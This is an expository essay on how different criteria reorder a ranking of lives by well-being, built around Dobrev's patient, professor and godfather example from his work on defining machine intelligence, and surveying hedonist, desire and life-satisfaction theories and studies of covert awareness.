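# Ranking lives by well-being: how the choice of criterion changes the order, and what follows for definitions of machine intelligence

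## The task of ranking lives, and an example with three lives

To rank two lives is to decide which went at least as well as the other. People do this when they say that a grandmother had a harder life than her children. Any such comparison needs a criterion, a single feature by which to rank, such as years lived, money earned or days spent in pain. Two criteria can put the same lives in opposite orders, and then the question of which life was better has no answer until someone chooses between the criteria or combines them.

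Ranking lives by well-being is mainly a problem in moral philosophy and the theory of choice, but it also comes up in attempts to define machine intelligence. Dimiter Dobrev, a mathematician at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, wanted to define artificial intelligence as a program that copes no worse than a human in an arbitrary world. This definition requires a way to rank the lives that programs and humans can lead. In *One talk about the Artificial Intelligence*, he compared the lives of a patient in a vegetative state, a university professor and a mafia godfather.

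### Well-being, moral worth and usefulness

Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the phrase "good for" to distinguish well-being from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is good, but it is not good for the painting. A donation to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but it may or may not be good for the donor.

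Chris Heathwood gives a starker example in *Faring Well and Getting What You Want* (2014), in which a bystander dies saving a child from a flash flood. The child benefits enormously and everyone admires the rescuer, but she gains nothing from the rescue. Heathwood also distinguishes excellence from well-being, since someone with a great talent for basketball may find the game dull and gain nothing by playing it well. The philosopher Fred Feldman likewise distinguishes the life that is good for the person from the morally good life and from the life that benefits others. In a ranking by well-being, the rescuer's courage therefore counts only to the extent that it made her own life better.

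Some things are good for a person only because of what they lead to. Heathwood's example is medicine, which benefits a person only through its effects. On most views the same is true of money, which is one of the criteria in Dobrev's comparison.

### Complete and partial rankings

The basic relation in a ranking is "at least as good as", written ≽. Life A is better than life B if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and the two are equally good if both hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the properties that such a relation may have, three of which matter for ranking lives.

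Reflexivity means that every life is at least as good as itself. The relation "at least as long as" is also reflexive, but "longer than" is not, since no life is longer than itself.

Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, if a life of ninety years is at least as long as one of eighty, and a life of eighty years is at least as long as one of seventy, then the life of ninety years is at least as long as the life of seventy.

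A ranking of lives is complete if, for any two lives A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Ranking lives by length gives a complete ranking. Suppose instead that one life counts as at least as good as another only if it is both at least as long and at least as rich. Then neither a long, poor life nor a short, rich one counts as at least as good as the other. A ranking that leaves some pairs of lives unordered is called a partial ranking.

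Philosophers dispute transitivity. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a device in his body that has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one step, which adds a negligible amount of pain and earns him $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Each step looks like an improvement, yet at 1,000 he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. If every setting is better than the one before it, transitivity implies that 1,000 is better than 0, but he prefers 0. Defenders of transitivity answer that people with circular preferences can lose money. A stamp collector who has stamp A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each of three exchanges and end up with A again, thirty cents poorer. This argument works only if each exchange is always worth some money to her.

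Ranking lives by a single number avoids the dispute, because "at least as large as" is reflexive, transitive and complete among numbers. However, someone must first find the right number to rank them by.

Completeness is the more contested property where lives are concerned. Joseph Raz's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career, say one with a little more pay, would have to be better than the clarinetist's, and that seems wrong. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. Whether two careers can be compared can also depend on the criterion. They may be easy to compare on financial stability but impossible to compare on the sense of purpose they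 bring.

Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, argue that comparative words like "better" allow every pair to be compared, and that several obviously valid inferences depend on this. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to one group of these arguments, which starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Other philosophers attribute the apparent gaps to vagueness. They think one of the standard relations may well hold between the lawyer and the clarinetist, but that it is indeterminate which.

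The cause of a gap matters to someone who has to build a ranking, because more information will close a gap that comes from ignorance about how the clarinetist's life went, but not one that arises because the two careers offer advantages nobody can compare. Some gaps do no harm, because a person who knows that she prefers one option to all the others doesn't need to rank the rest.

### States, actions and observations

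Dobrev's comparison of lives began with an article in *PC Magazine Bulgaria* in November 2000. There Dobrev, in *AI*, described a program that lives in a world step by step. At step i the world is in a state sᵢ, the program receives an observation vᵢ and responds with an action dᵢ. Two functions connect them:

sᵢ₊₁ = World(sᵢ, dᵢ)

vᵢ = View(sᵢ)

The state and the action together determine the next state, and the state alone determines the observation. The world is in state s₀ when the program is born.

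The tic-tac-toe game in *Giving the AI definition a form suitable for the engineer* (Dobrev, 2013) shows why states and observations need separate letters. The program looks at the board through an eye that sees one square at a time. It can move the eye, place a cross or ask for a new game. The state includes the whole board and the position of the eye, but the program observes only what is in one square and any score it has just received.

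A life is the whole record of such steps from start to end. To compare lives, Dobrev introduced in the article of 2000 an evaluation of whether one row of observations v₀, v₁, v₂, … is better than another, and named it "the meaning of life". Dobrev's phrase refers only to a ranking of lives, whereas Heathwood uses the same phrase for something that varies independently of how well off a person is. Dobrev explained the evaluation by remarking that most people think they have spent their lives better if they have seen more Swiss resorts and fewer coal mines. For the program, two bits in each observation, "victory" and "loss", take the place of the resorts and the mines.

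This claim about most people rests on common sense alone, and a reader soon objected. In a newsgroup exchange, *Discussion in comp.ai.philosophy*, Bajszar and Dobrev (2000) debated whether pain and joy are enough to evaluate a life. George Bajszar thought that people draw meaning from the rules of their societies, such as marriage, and that Robinson Crusoe's life became worse on his island because he could no longer express himself there. Dobrev agreed that his own evaluation was too simple and not the one people use. The resorts and coal mines are therefore best read as stand-ins for whatever a ranking counts as good and bad.

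*A Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (Dobrev, 2004) gives the exact version. It classes some observations as good and others as bad, and defines the value of a finite life as the number of good observations minus the number of bad ones. The calculation does not use states or actions, so two lives with the same observations get the same value even if they take place in very different worlds.

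Dobrev obtained a complete ranking with ties, which determines which of any two finite lives is at least as good as the other. For example, a life with one good and one bad observation has the value 0, and so does a life with neither. Dobrev called the result a linear order, but in mathematics that term usually rules out ties between different items.

Infinite lives are harder to rank. In the 2013 paper, Dobrev considered the value of longer and longer initial segments of an infinite life, using, for instance, the average score so far. If the averages approach a limit, that limit is the value of the life. If they keep oscillating instead, the value is only an interval, and the life is better than another only if its entire interval lies above the other's.

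Suppose that a good step scores 1 and a bad step 0, and that in one life good and bad spells alternate, each twice as long as the last. The average keeps swinging between roughly one third and two thirds. In a second life, which goes good, bad, good, bad, the average approaches one half. Since one half lies inside the first life's interval, the ranking does not order the two lives. Dobrev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the summary of his doctoral thesis, took the midpoint of the interval as the success of a life like the first, a convention that makes the two lives comparable.

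### The patient, the professor and the godfather

The three lives come from a talk Dobrev gave at the Logic Colloquium, a meeting of mathematical logicians. The talk took place on 5 August 2009, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page listing his works. He pictured all the lives a person could have as a tree. Birth is the root, the branches fork with every possible observation and action, and a single life is one path. A policy, called a strategy in the slides, picks one action for every situation.

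Dobrev wanted to call a program intelligent if its policy is good enough. A policy leads to some lives and away from others, and we can judge it only by comparing those lives with the ones other policies lead to. For example, a policy of taking whatever work pays best, legal or not, may lead to the life of a mafia godfather. Whether that policy is good depends on how the godfather's life compares with, say, a professor's. Dobrev therefore needed a ranking of lives before he could define anything else.

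Dobrev counted seeing a Swiss resort as good and working in a coal mine as bad. The patient, whom the slides call "a Vegetable", comes first because the hospital is in a Swiss resort. The professor comes second, seeing a resort only when the Logic Colloquium meets in Switzerland. The godfather comes last because he ends his life in prison and works in a mine. Dobrev added that the order would be reversed if the criterion were money.

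The slides contain no numbers. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Life | Resort days | Mine days | Resort days minus mine days | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | $0 |
| Professor | 30 | 0 | 30 | $2 million |
| Godfather | 20 | 2,000 | −1,980 | $50 million |

Ranking the lives by resort days minus mine days gives the order patient, professor, godfather. Ranking them by money gives godfather, professor, patient. A pair of lives shows a reversal when one criterion puts life A above life B and another puts B above A. All three pairs show a reversal here, which is the most possible with three lives, although the professor is in the middle both times.

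One life dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Ranking lives only by dominance is safe, because it relies only on comparisons on which every criterion agrees, but it gives a partial ranking. If resort days, mine days and money are the three criteria, it leaves all three pairs of lives uncompared. The professor has more resort days and fewer mine days than the godfather, but less money. The patient has more resort days than the professor and the same number of mine days, but less money. The patient also has more resort days and fewer mine days than the godfather, but far less money.

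The godfather's crimes don't affect either order. He comes last by resort days minus mine days because of the days he himself worked in the mine, and first by money regardless of how he got it. The harm to his victims would count in a ranking by moral worth, and the professor might well do better in a ranking by usefulness to others, but neither would be a ranking by well-being.

### The choices that a ranking requires

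Ranking the three lives requires first deciding which facts about a life count. The patient, who is aware of nothing, spends 3,000 days in a hospital at a resort. If a resort day counts only when the person is aware of the resort, the patient's value falls from 3,000 to 0, and the professor moves into first place with 30.

We also need a theory of well-being to explain why a fact about a life should count in the ranking. Days in a resort might be good because they are pleasant or because people want them, and some goods might benefit a person whether or not she wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

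Another difficulty is that subtracting mine days from resort days ignores when the days occur. Some philosophers hold that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total well-being. The godfather spends his 2,000 days in the mine at the end of his life. On this view, his life would have been better if he had spent them there as a young man, but his score would still be −1,980.

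The remaining choice is how to combine criteria that have no common unit. To rank lives by resort days, mine days and dollars together, someone must decide how many days in the mine $50 million makes up for, or whether any amount of money could make up for them.

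## Deciding which facts about a life count

Dobrev's notation records a life as three sequences, of states, observations and actions, and a ranking of lives could use all three. In his 2004 definition, Dobrev used only the observations because, he argued, neither our actions nor the actual states of the world matter, only "what we view as a result of our activity".

This restates the restriction more than it argues for it. Someone who thinks that labour is bad in itself, or that a rich person is well off whether or not she knows she is rich, would reject the restriction. An example in the same paper could support it. Dobrev describes two worlds that return the same observations whatever sequence of actions the program tries. The program could not find out by any experiment which world it lives in, and it seems odd that its life should go better in one than in the other. But this shows only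 that the program could never detect the difference. It leaves open whether an undetectable difference can still affect how well a life goes.

In the 2013 paper, Dobrev argued that a device must be able to calculate its own success at any moment, so the calculation may use only the score signals, the part of its input that reports results such as victory or loss. This practical argument makes sense for an engineer, because a program cannot aim at a number it cannot calculate. It is weaker for judging how well a human life went, because a biographer can consider things her subject never learned.

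Dobrev kept the restriction even after he changed the notation. *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition* (Dobrev, 2022) writes a life as a sequence a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, … of actions and observations, so actions are now part of the life. It divides the earlier value by the life's length and makes a deduction if the program's model of the world breaks down, but replacing one action with another that leads to the same observations still doesn't change the value. *How Can We Ensure That AI is a Nice Guy?* (Dobrev, Popov and Tzanov, 2024) gives up the fixed criterion of wins and losses and describes human pleasure and pain as "only indications" of success.

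### Places, labour and money

The three criteria in the example of the patient, the professor and the godfather use different rows. Dobrev does not point this out, but a change in his wording suggests it. In his 2000 article, he wrote of people who have *seen* more Swiss resorts and fewer coal mines. In his 2009 slides, it is good to *see* a resort and bad to *work* in a mine. Seeing a mine is an observation, while working in one is an action. A tourist can see a mine without working in it, so her visit counts against her only under the first wording.

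Money belongs in the third row because an account balance is part of the state of the world and stays the same whether or not the owner looks at it.

A ranking of observations can therefore count labour or money only through signs of them, such as a sore back and the smell of coal dust for labour, or a bank statement for money. The artificial worlds in Dobrev's *Formal Definition of AI* (2005) also rely on signs, but these always arrive and are always correct. The worlds are made up of games, in which victory, loss and a draw each have a special state that produces its own letter in the program's input. The program therefore gets credit for winning, which is a fact about the world. For worlds with an element of chance, Dobrev also assumed that the program detects every random change at once. He saw no sense in supposing one that can never be detected.

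Human lives come with no such guarantee. If the professor's bank lost his $2 million and sent him false statements until he died, he would still have $2 million according to the statements, but a ranking by money would tie him with the patient, who has nothing. If an aunt left the patient $60 million without changing anything he observes, he would pass the godfather, who has $50 million, and rank first by money.

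Signs of labour can mislead in the same way. Suppose a fit miner and a frail miner dig for the same number of hours. They rank equally if we count hours of work, but the frail miner's life looks harder if we count aches and tiredness. Perhaps it was harder, and perhaps we should have counted tiredness from the start. In that case, the criterion is tiredness, and labour matters only as a cause of it.

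Someone who wants to rank lives by money could ask for a better sign of wealth, such as a score that always matches a person's true wealth. The ranking would then formally depend only on what the person observes. But whoever issues the score would have to know the person's account balance, so the order would still depend on the state of the world.

### The experience requirement

Some philosophers say that the professor's life was no worse for a loss he never discovered. They accept the experience requirement, which says that nothing affects a person's well-being unless it affects her experience. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) explains the reasoning by asking how something can have affected me if I never feel its impact. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter, accept the requirement. So do some other philosophers, who, according to the Stanford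 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that conscious experience can be valuable for reasons unrelated to how pleasant it is.

The requirement has a stronger and a weaker reading, which are easy to confuse. On the stronger reading, two lives with the same experiences are always equally good. On the weaker reading, a fact counts only if it affects experience, but it may then count for more than the feelings it causes. Suppose the professor finds out about his loss and is miserable until he dies. In another version of his life, the money is safe, but he believes a false report that it is gone and is miserable in exactly the same way. The two versions are equally good on the stronger reading, but on the weaker one the version with the real loss may be worse, because the loss affected his experience.

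Dobrev's ranking always gives the same value to lives with the same observations, where an observation is whatever input arrives at a given step. This resembles the stronger reading, but receiving an input is not the same as having an experience. A camera, for example, receives input without experiencing anything. Two hotel guests can look at the same mountains and receive the same light while one is delighted and the other is gloomy about his divorce. The experience requirement allows us to rank their afternoons differently, but Dobrev's method gives them the same value unless the delight and the gloom are themselves among the inputs.

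### The experience machine

The best-known argument against the stronger reading is a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, a machine could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. You might seem to write a great novel, bring about world peace or attend an early Rolling Stones concert. You would not know that you were on the machine, and it would never break down. Would your life go better if you plugged in?

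If only experience matters, your life would go better if you plugged into Nozick's experience machine, provided that the machine gave you better experiences than you would otherwise have. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. If he was right, and if it would be a mistake because it would be worse for you, then something other than experience affects how well a life goes.

A life on the experience machine ranks very high by Dobrev's criterion. A person who sees a Swiss resort on it every day for 80 years collects 29,200 good observations, against 3,000 for the patient, and a program that could feed itself good observations would benefit in the same way. Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine involve facts that Dobrev left out. He argued that we want to "do certain things", which concerns actions, and that the machine would confine us to a "man-made reality", which concerns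 the state of the world. He also thought that we want to be a certain way, and a person on the machine could believe she was brave without ever having faced danger.

People might refuse to enter the machine for reasons unrelated to their own well-being. They may think they have a duty to help others, which they couldn't do from inside it. The Happier Lives Institute removes this reason by asking you to imagine you are the last person alive. Others may dislike the loneliness, or the thought that everything has been decided for them. We can change the machine so that its users make genuine choices and meet one another in a shared virtual world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this still won't satisfy many who reject hedonism.

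Another defence of the view that only experience matters appeals to externalism, the theory that facts outside a person help to determine the content of her mental states. On this theory, really writing a novel is a different experience from seeming to write one, even if the two feel the same. A real life could then be better than one that merely feels the same, even if only experience matters. According to the encyclopedia, this defence concedes too much, because if the world can change the content of my experience without my being able to notice, it is hard to see why it could not change the value of my life directly.

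Another reply is that people may refuse to plug in because they are attached to the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Nozick's question cannot separate this attachment from a concern for reality, because people's current life is also their real one. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking people to imagine that they had been on a machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. Many preferred to stay, especially if leaving meant going to a prison cell. Dan Weijers asked people to judge on behalf of a stranger who had already been living partly on a machine and partly in the real world. Opinion was much more evenly divided than it is about Nozick's original case.

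These results weaken the argument from the machine. Fewer people refuse the machine when the real life is not the familiar one, so familiarity probably explains some of the refusal. But the results don't show that reality counts for nothing. People who would rather stay on the machine than go to prison may care about reality but care more about avoiding prison. In the reversed case, people who choose to leave give up the only life they know, so status quo bias cannot explain their choice.

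In another version of the argument, nobody has to give up any pleasure. Two novelists have lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, but one writes her books and has readers, while the other is on the machine. If the first life is even slightly better for the person who lives it, then two lives with the same experiences can differ in well-being, and the stronger reading of the experience requirement is false. This seems to me the part of Nozick's argument that is still sound.

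 Status quo bias has little hold on this version, because neither life is the one that the person judging already has.

Hedonists can still question the intuition itself, which is their strongest reply according to the encyclopedia. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they never become absorbed in a book or a game. Those who believe that such activities are valuable in themselves get more. We would therefore expect people to believe that real achievements matter in themselves even if only pleasure mattered. This explains how the belief could be common and false, but it gives no independent reason to think it is false.

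### What the patient gets from the view

The patient is in some ways the opposite of a person on the machine. He really is in a Swiss resort, but if he is unconscious he experiences nothing of it. Light from the mountains may still reach his eyes, so he may receive the input that Dobrev's ranking treats as good. A hedonist would give an unconscious patient no credit for this input, because he does not enjoy it.

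Counting enjoyment also affects the other two lives. In the invented figures below, the professor is aware of the resort on all 30 days there but spends 18 of them worrying about his lecture.

| Resort days that count | Patient | Professor | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days spent at a resort | 3,000 | 30 | 20 |
| Days on which the person is aware of the resort | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Days on which the person enjoys the resort | 0 | 12 | 20 |

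Suppose the godfather hated each of his 2,000 days in the mine. If we subtract unpleasant days from enjoyable ones, the professor comes first with 12, the patient second with 0 and the godfather last with −1,980. The patient gets nothing for the view, but he ranks above the godfather because his days contain no suffering. If the godfather didn't mind the work, his days in the mine would count as zero, and his 20 enjoyable days would put him first.

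### Whether the patient is aware

So far the patient's score has depended on the assumption that he is unconscious. Doctors usually judge whether a patient is conscious by asking him to do something, such as squeeze a hand. A patient who does not respond may be unaware, but *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* points out that the failure can arise at any step between hearing the command and moving.

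In 2006 researchers reported on a young woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, in which a patient is awake but shows no sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis while they scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity. According to *Consensus on covert awareness*, her brain activity resembled that of healthy people doing the same task.

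Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for such responses in 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres in several countries. Trained staff first examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within a week, the centres gave the patients tasks such as imagining a game of tennis or opening and closing a hand, and looked for a response with fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp), or both.

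Of the 241 patients who had shown no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in the scanner or on EEG. The 241 included people who showed some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, but Dobrev's patient belongs with those in a coma or vegetative state. The percentages in the paper imply that about 28 of roughly 140 such patients responded, or one in five.

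The tests also missed many patients who could follow commands. Of the 112 patients who had responded at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tasks may require more memory and sustained attention than squeezing a hand, and note that the centres chose strict methods to avoid false positives. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a patient is unaware.

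The 25% figure describes the patients studied, not unresponsive patients in general. The researchers did not sample patients at random, and those with long-standing injuries had all survived long enough to reach a specialist centre. The share of patients with a hidden response ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, which used different tasks and methods of analysis.

More recent work suggests that some positive results may be wrong. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published methods for detecting responses to commands on EEG. They ran them on recordings from 974 patients who had received no study command, so any reported response had to be false. Three of the ten methods reported responses in 14% to 23% of the patients. The same three gave similar rates in 730 new patients, while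 the other seven stayed below 7%. With one of the three, repeating the test raised the share of patients with at least one positive result from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

All three methods could also detect genuine responses, and one was easy to repair. It had treated several measurements from the same command as independent. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, its rate of false responses in new patients fell from 23% to under 1%. Their exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the original publications did not specify some details. Two reconstructions of one method indicated responses in 27% and 96% of the same recordings. Gorenshtein and colleagues also did not retest the patients in the study by Bodien and colleagues, so their results do not show how many of those 60 responses were false.

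A genuine response shows that a patient understood an instruction and kept at a mental task for several minutes. It does not show the facts that matter most for the ranking, such as whether he can see the mountains or likes being there. He may be in pain, which doctors still assess too little and often undertreat in people with such injuries, according to *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients*.

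Suppose each of the patient's 3,000 days counts as 1 if he enjoyed it, −1 if he suffered and 0 if he felt nothing. If we don't know what he felt, his total could be anywhere from −3,000 to 3,000. The professor's 12 and the godfather's −1,980 both fall inside that range, so the patient could come first, second or last.

More information could close this gap. In a later study that used the tennis task with 54 patients, one patient answered yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining one kind of activity for yes and another for no. Doctors could ask a patient who can do this whether he is in pain and whether he enjoys the view.

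## Choosing a theory of well-being

Suppose the patient's doctors ask whether he enjoys the view every day, and he imagines tennis to answer yes. They would then know how he feels. To judge how well his life is going, they would also have to know whether enjoyment makes a life go well, and whether anything else does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of well-being has to explain both which things make up well-being and why those things are good for the person who has them. Philosophers can agree on one and disagree on the other. A hedonist and a desire theorist might both believe that only pleasant experiences improve a life, the hedonist because such experiences are pleasant and the desire theorist because she thinks people want nothing else. These two would rank all lives in the same order, so their dispute affects the ranking only if someone wants something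 other than pleasure.

### Means and ends

Hooker holds in *The Elements of Well-Being* that money is good only as a means, and nearly every theory implies the same. On these theories, the godfather's $50 million did not benefit him until it brought him something else. A miser who wants money for its own sake comes closest to an exception. On a desire theory, his fortune benefits him even if he never spends it, but only because he wants it, just as stamps benefit a collector who wants them.

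Labour is harder to classify. To a hedonist, an unpleasant hour in a mine is bad for the miner, though it is a means to other goods if it earns wages. It may also be good in itself if it is part of an achievement. Hooker follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka in holding that extended and difficult achievements are more significant than narrow and easy ones. On that view, ten hard years spent on a theorem count in the professor's favour partly because they were hard, whereas a ranking by how much hard labour a person avoided would count them against the professor. The godfather's digging was also hard, but he did it under guard and for no purpose of his own.

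A hedonist values a Swiss resort only for the pleasure people get from it. Someone might reply that seeing beautiful mountains is good in itself, but Hooker thinks this depends on what beauty is. If beauty is like deliciousness, and each person can only report what she happens to like, then a fine view adds nothing beyond the pleasure or friendship it leads to. If some things really are beautiful, a visitor who appreciates them gains a kind of knowledge, which Hooker counts as good in itself. Either way, the view does not benefit a patient who is unaware of it.

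The reversal in Dobrev's example could therefore come from a disagreement about the evidence or about what makes a life go well. Two people who both think that only pleasure counts might rank the three men differently because one estimates pleasure from resort days and the other from money. A full record of how the men felt would settle their disagreement. If one person cares about pleasure and the other about achievement, they could read the same record and still disagree. To tell which kind of disagreement is behind a reversal, we can ask whether it would remain if everyone knew all the facts about the lives.

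The usefulness of an indicator also depends on the theory of well-being. According to the Happier Lives Institute, a high income has a larger effect on how satisfied people are with their lives than on how they feel from moment to moment. Income is therefore a better indicator of well-being if well-being is life satisfaction than if it is pleasure.

### The three lives in more detail

The professor and the godfather spent a small part of their lives in resorts and mines, and most theories of well-being also take the rest into account. The invented figures below cover each life from the age of twenty, when the patient had an accident and permanently lost consciousness. The godfather's unpleasant days include his 2,000 in the mine. The figures leave out days that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

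| | Patient | Professor | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant days | 0 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Unpleasant days | 0 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| What he most wanted | To live in the mountains | To prove a certain theorem | To be rich and to die a free man |
| What he got | A hospital bed in the mountains | A proof | Riches, and death in prison |
| How he rated his life at the end, from 0 to 10 | No rating | 7 | 3 |

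### Hedonism

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The view is attractive mainly because pleasure seems good to almost everyone who feels it, and because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who doesn't enjoy it at all.

Subtracting unpleasant days from pleasant ones gives the godfather 6,000, the professor 3,000 and the patient 0. The godfather now comes first because he enjoyed so much of his life before prison. He came last when we counted only days in resorts and mines.

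Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher whose hedonism is the simplest version, measured pleasures and pains by their intensity as well as their duration, so counting days is still not enough. If each day in the mine was x times as bad as an ordinary pleasant day was good, the godfather's total is 10,000 − 2,000 − 2,000x. He falls below the professor if x is greater than 2.5, and below the patient if x is greater than 4. A hedonist therefore cannot rank these lives without knowing how bad the mine was.

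Bentham's method assumes that we can measure all pleasures on one scale. Critics object that the pleasures of eating a hamburger, watching a Shakespeare play and playing water polo have no feeling in common. Hedonists can reply that red and blue look nothing alike but are both colours. This explains how such different experiences can all be pleasures, but it doesn't give us a way to measure one against another.

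Thomas Carlyle called hedonism a "philosophy of swine" because it puts the lowest pleasures on a level with the highest. John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as in duration and intensity, and that people who know both kinds prefer the higher. Mill could rank the professor above the godfather by arguing that understanding a proof is a better pleasure than a good dinner. But if it is better because it is nobler, then nobility seems to matter as well as pleasure, and Mill is no longer a hedonist. He could say that nobility makes the experience more pleasant, but then it is unclear why he needed quality as a separate measure.

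The most serious objection to hedonism is still the experience machine, and Hooker has an example that makes a similar point without one. An amateur detective spends the last five years of her life trying to discover what happened to a missing child, and dies wrongly believing that she has solved the case. Her life felt just as it would have if she had been right, so a hedonist must say that the failure did not make it worse for her. In the same way, the professor keeps his 3,000 even if his proof contains a mistake that nobody notices until after his funeral. Hedonists can explain our discomfort as they explain our dislike of the machine, by saying that people who believe success matters in itself get more pleasure from what they do.

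### Desire theories

According to desire theories, a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she finds out. The detective wanted to solve the case, so feeling as if she had solved it did not satisfy her desire. People care about many things besides their own experiences, and on these theories, getting those things also makes them better off.

The theory owes much of its popularity to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices. They could then use money as a standard, for instance by asking how much someone would pay for a holiday. Dobrev's example uses money differently. A man's bank balance shows only what he could afford, not how much he wants his freedom, which we could partly judge from the price he would pay for it.

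Not every desire seems to count toward well-being. An angry boy whose mother won't let him go to a nightclub may briefly want to kill himself to punish her. Fulfilling that desire would clearly not make his life go as well as possible. A theory based only on present desires wrongly implies that it would, and the obvious remedy is to add up the desires a person fulfils over a whole life.

The philosopher Derek Parfit used the example of an addictive drug to show the problem with adding up fulfilled desires. The drug gives no pleasure, but anyone who has taken it wakes each morning with a strong desire for more and suffers without it. It is free and never runs out. An addict therefore fulfils one more strong desire every day, yet nobody has reason to start. The godfather may have been in a similar position. If each million made him want another, and he got fifty more this way, the sum includes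 fifty fulfilled desires that his own success created.

Parfit suggested counting only global desires, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Most people do not want an addict's life, so a global theory implies that the drug is bad for them. But people can form desires about their whole lives while knowing very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener but has no idea what either life would be like, so he chooses to stay, even though he might well have been better off outside.

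According to informed desire theories, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. In an example that John Rawls made famous, a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept the implication that counting grass would be the best life for her, provided that she isn't suffering from a neurosis. Hooker disagrees, because he thinks the counting itself would do her no good, though any pleasure she got from it would.

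A more general objection is that desire theories reverse the order of explanation. We want to write a great novel because we think it would be good to have written one, and it seems wrong to say that it is good because we want it. This objection is harder to answer than those based on strange desires, because it applies to even the most sensible ones. Defenders can distinguish between a good novel and a novel that is good for its author. The book's merits may explain why she wants to write it, while her desire to write it may explain why finishing it benefits her and would not benefit her brother, who has no such desire. This reply seems fair where people merely have different tastes, but it is less convincing about pain, which seems bad for us before we form any view about it.

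The three lives rank differently on each version. If we add up every desire, the godfather probably comes first. If we count only the desires the table lists about a whole life, the professor got what he wanted and the godfather got half of it. The patient appears to tie with the professor, because he lives in the mountains. But he presumably wanted to be awake there, and if so his desire is unfulfilled and he comes last. To rank the lives, we therefore need to know exactly what each man wanted, how strongly, and at what age.

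To apply an informed desire theory, we also need to know what the godfather would have wanted if he had foreseen the mine. Perhaps he would have preferred to keep a shop, but giving him one would not have fulfilled any desire he actually had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a theory on which the shop would benefit him anyway is really an objective list theory that uses informed desires to find out what is good.

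### Life satisfaction theories

Researchers often measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. The British Treasury uses the answers as its main measure when it appraises policies by their effect on well-being. Plant (2025) points out in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* that one could use these surveys for purely practical reasons, since the data are plentiful and easy to collect. A life satisfaction theory makes the further claim that well-being consists in the person's own judgement of how her life is going.

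The argument for the life-satisfaction theory is that each person has authority over her own life. Two examples from the philosopher Dan Haybron show how far satisfaction can differ from pleasure. A gloomy philosopher may feel low on most days and still be satisfied with his life because he thinks his work is worthwhile. Someone in a small town may have pleasant days and be dissatisfied because she longs for the city.

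A hedonist also thinks it is good to be satisfied with one's life, but only because it feels good. Plant argues that life satisfaction theorists cannot give the same reason, because every other pleasant feeling would then count too, and their theory would become hedonism. They have to hold that a favourable judgement of one's life matters in itself, apart from how it feels.

Philosophers disagree about whether the life-satisfaction theory is a separate theory. Plant thinks it is a version of Parfit's global desire theory, since people judge their lives by how well those lives match what they want overall. Haybron treats the two as different, because satisfaction is an attitude and the fulfilment of a desire is a state of the world. The professor whose bank sends him false statements could be satisfied with his savings even though his wish for savings is unfulfilled. The two theories are closer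 in L. W. Sumner's version, which counts a person's satisfaction only if it is informed and her own.

The first of Plant's two objections is that the theory allows people to decide how well their lives are going for any reason and at any time. If the godfather resolved in prison to judge his life only by whether he still had hair, he could raise his well-being to 10 in an afternoon. It is hard to see how Sumner's conditions would exclude this judgement. They exclude judgements that rest on false beliefs or on someone else's manipulation, but the godfather knows he has hair, and the standard is his own.

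The other objection is that children and some animals cannot judge their lives as a whole, so the theory implies that nothing can go well or badly for them. Defenders could apply a different theory to these cases, such as hedonism, but would then have to explain why pleasure matters only for those who cannot judge their lives.

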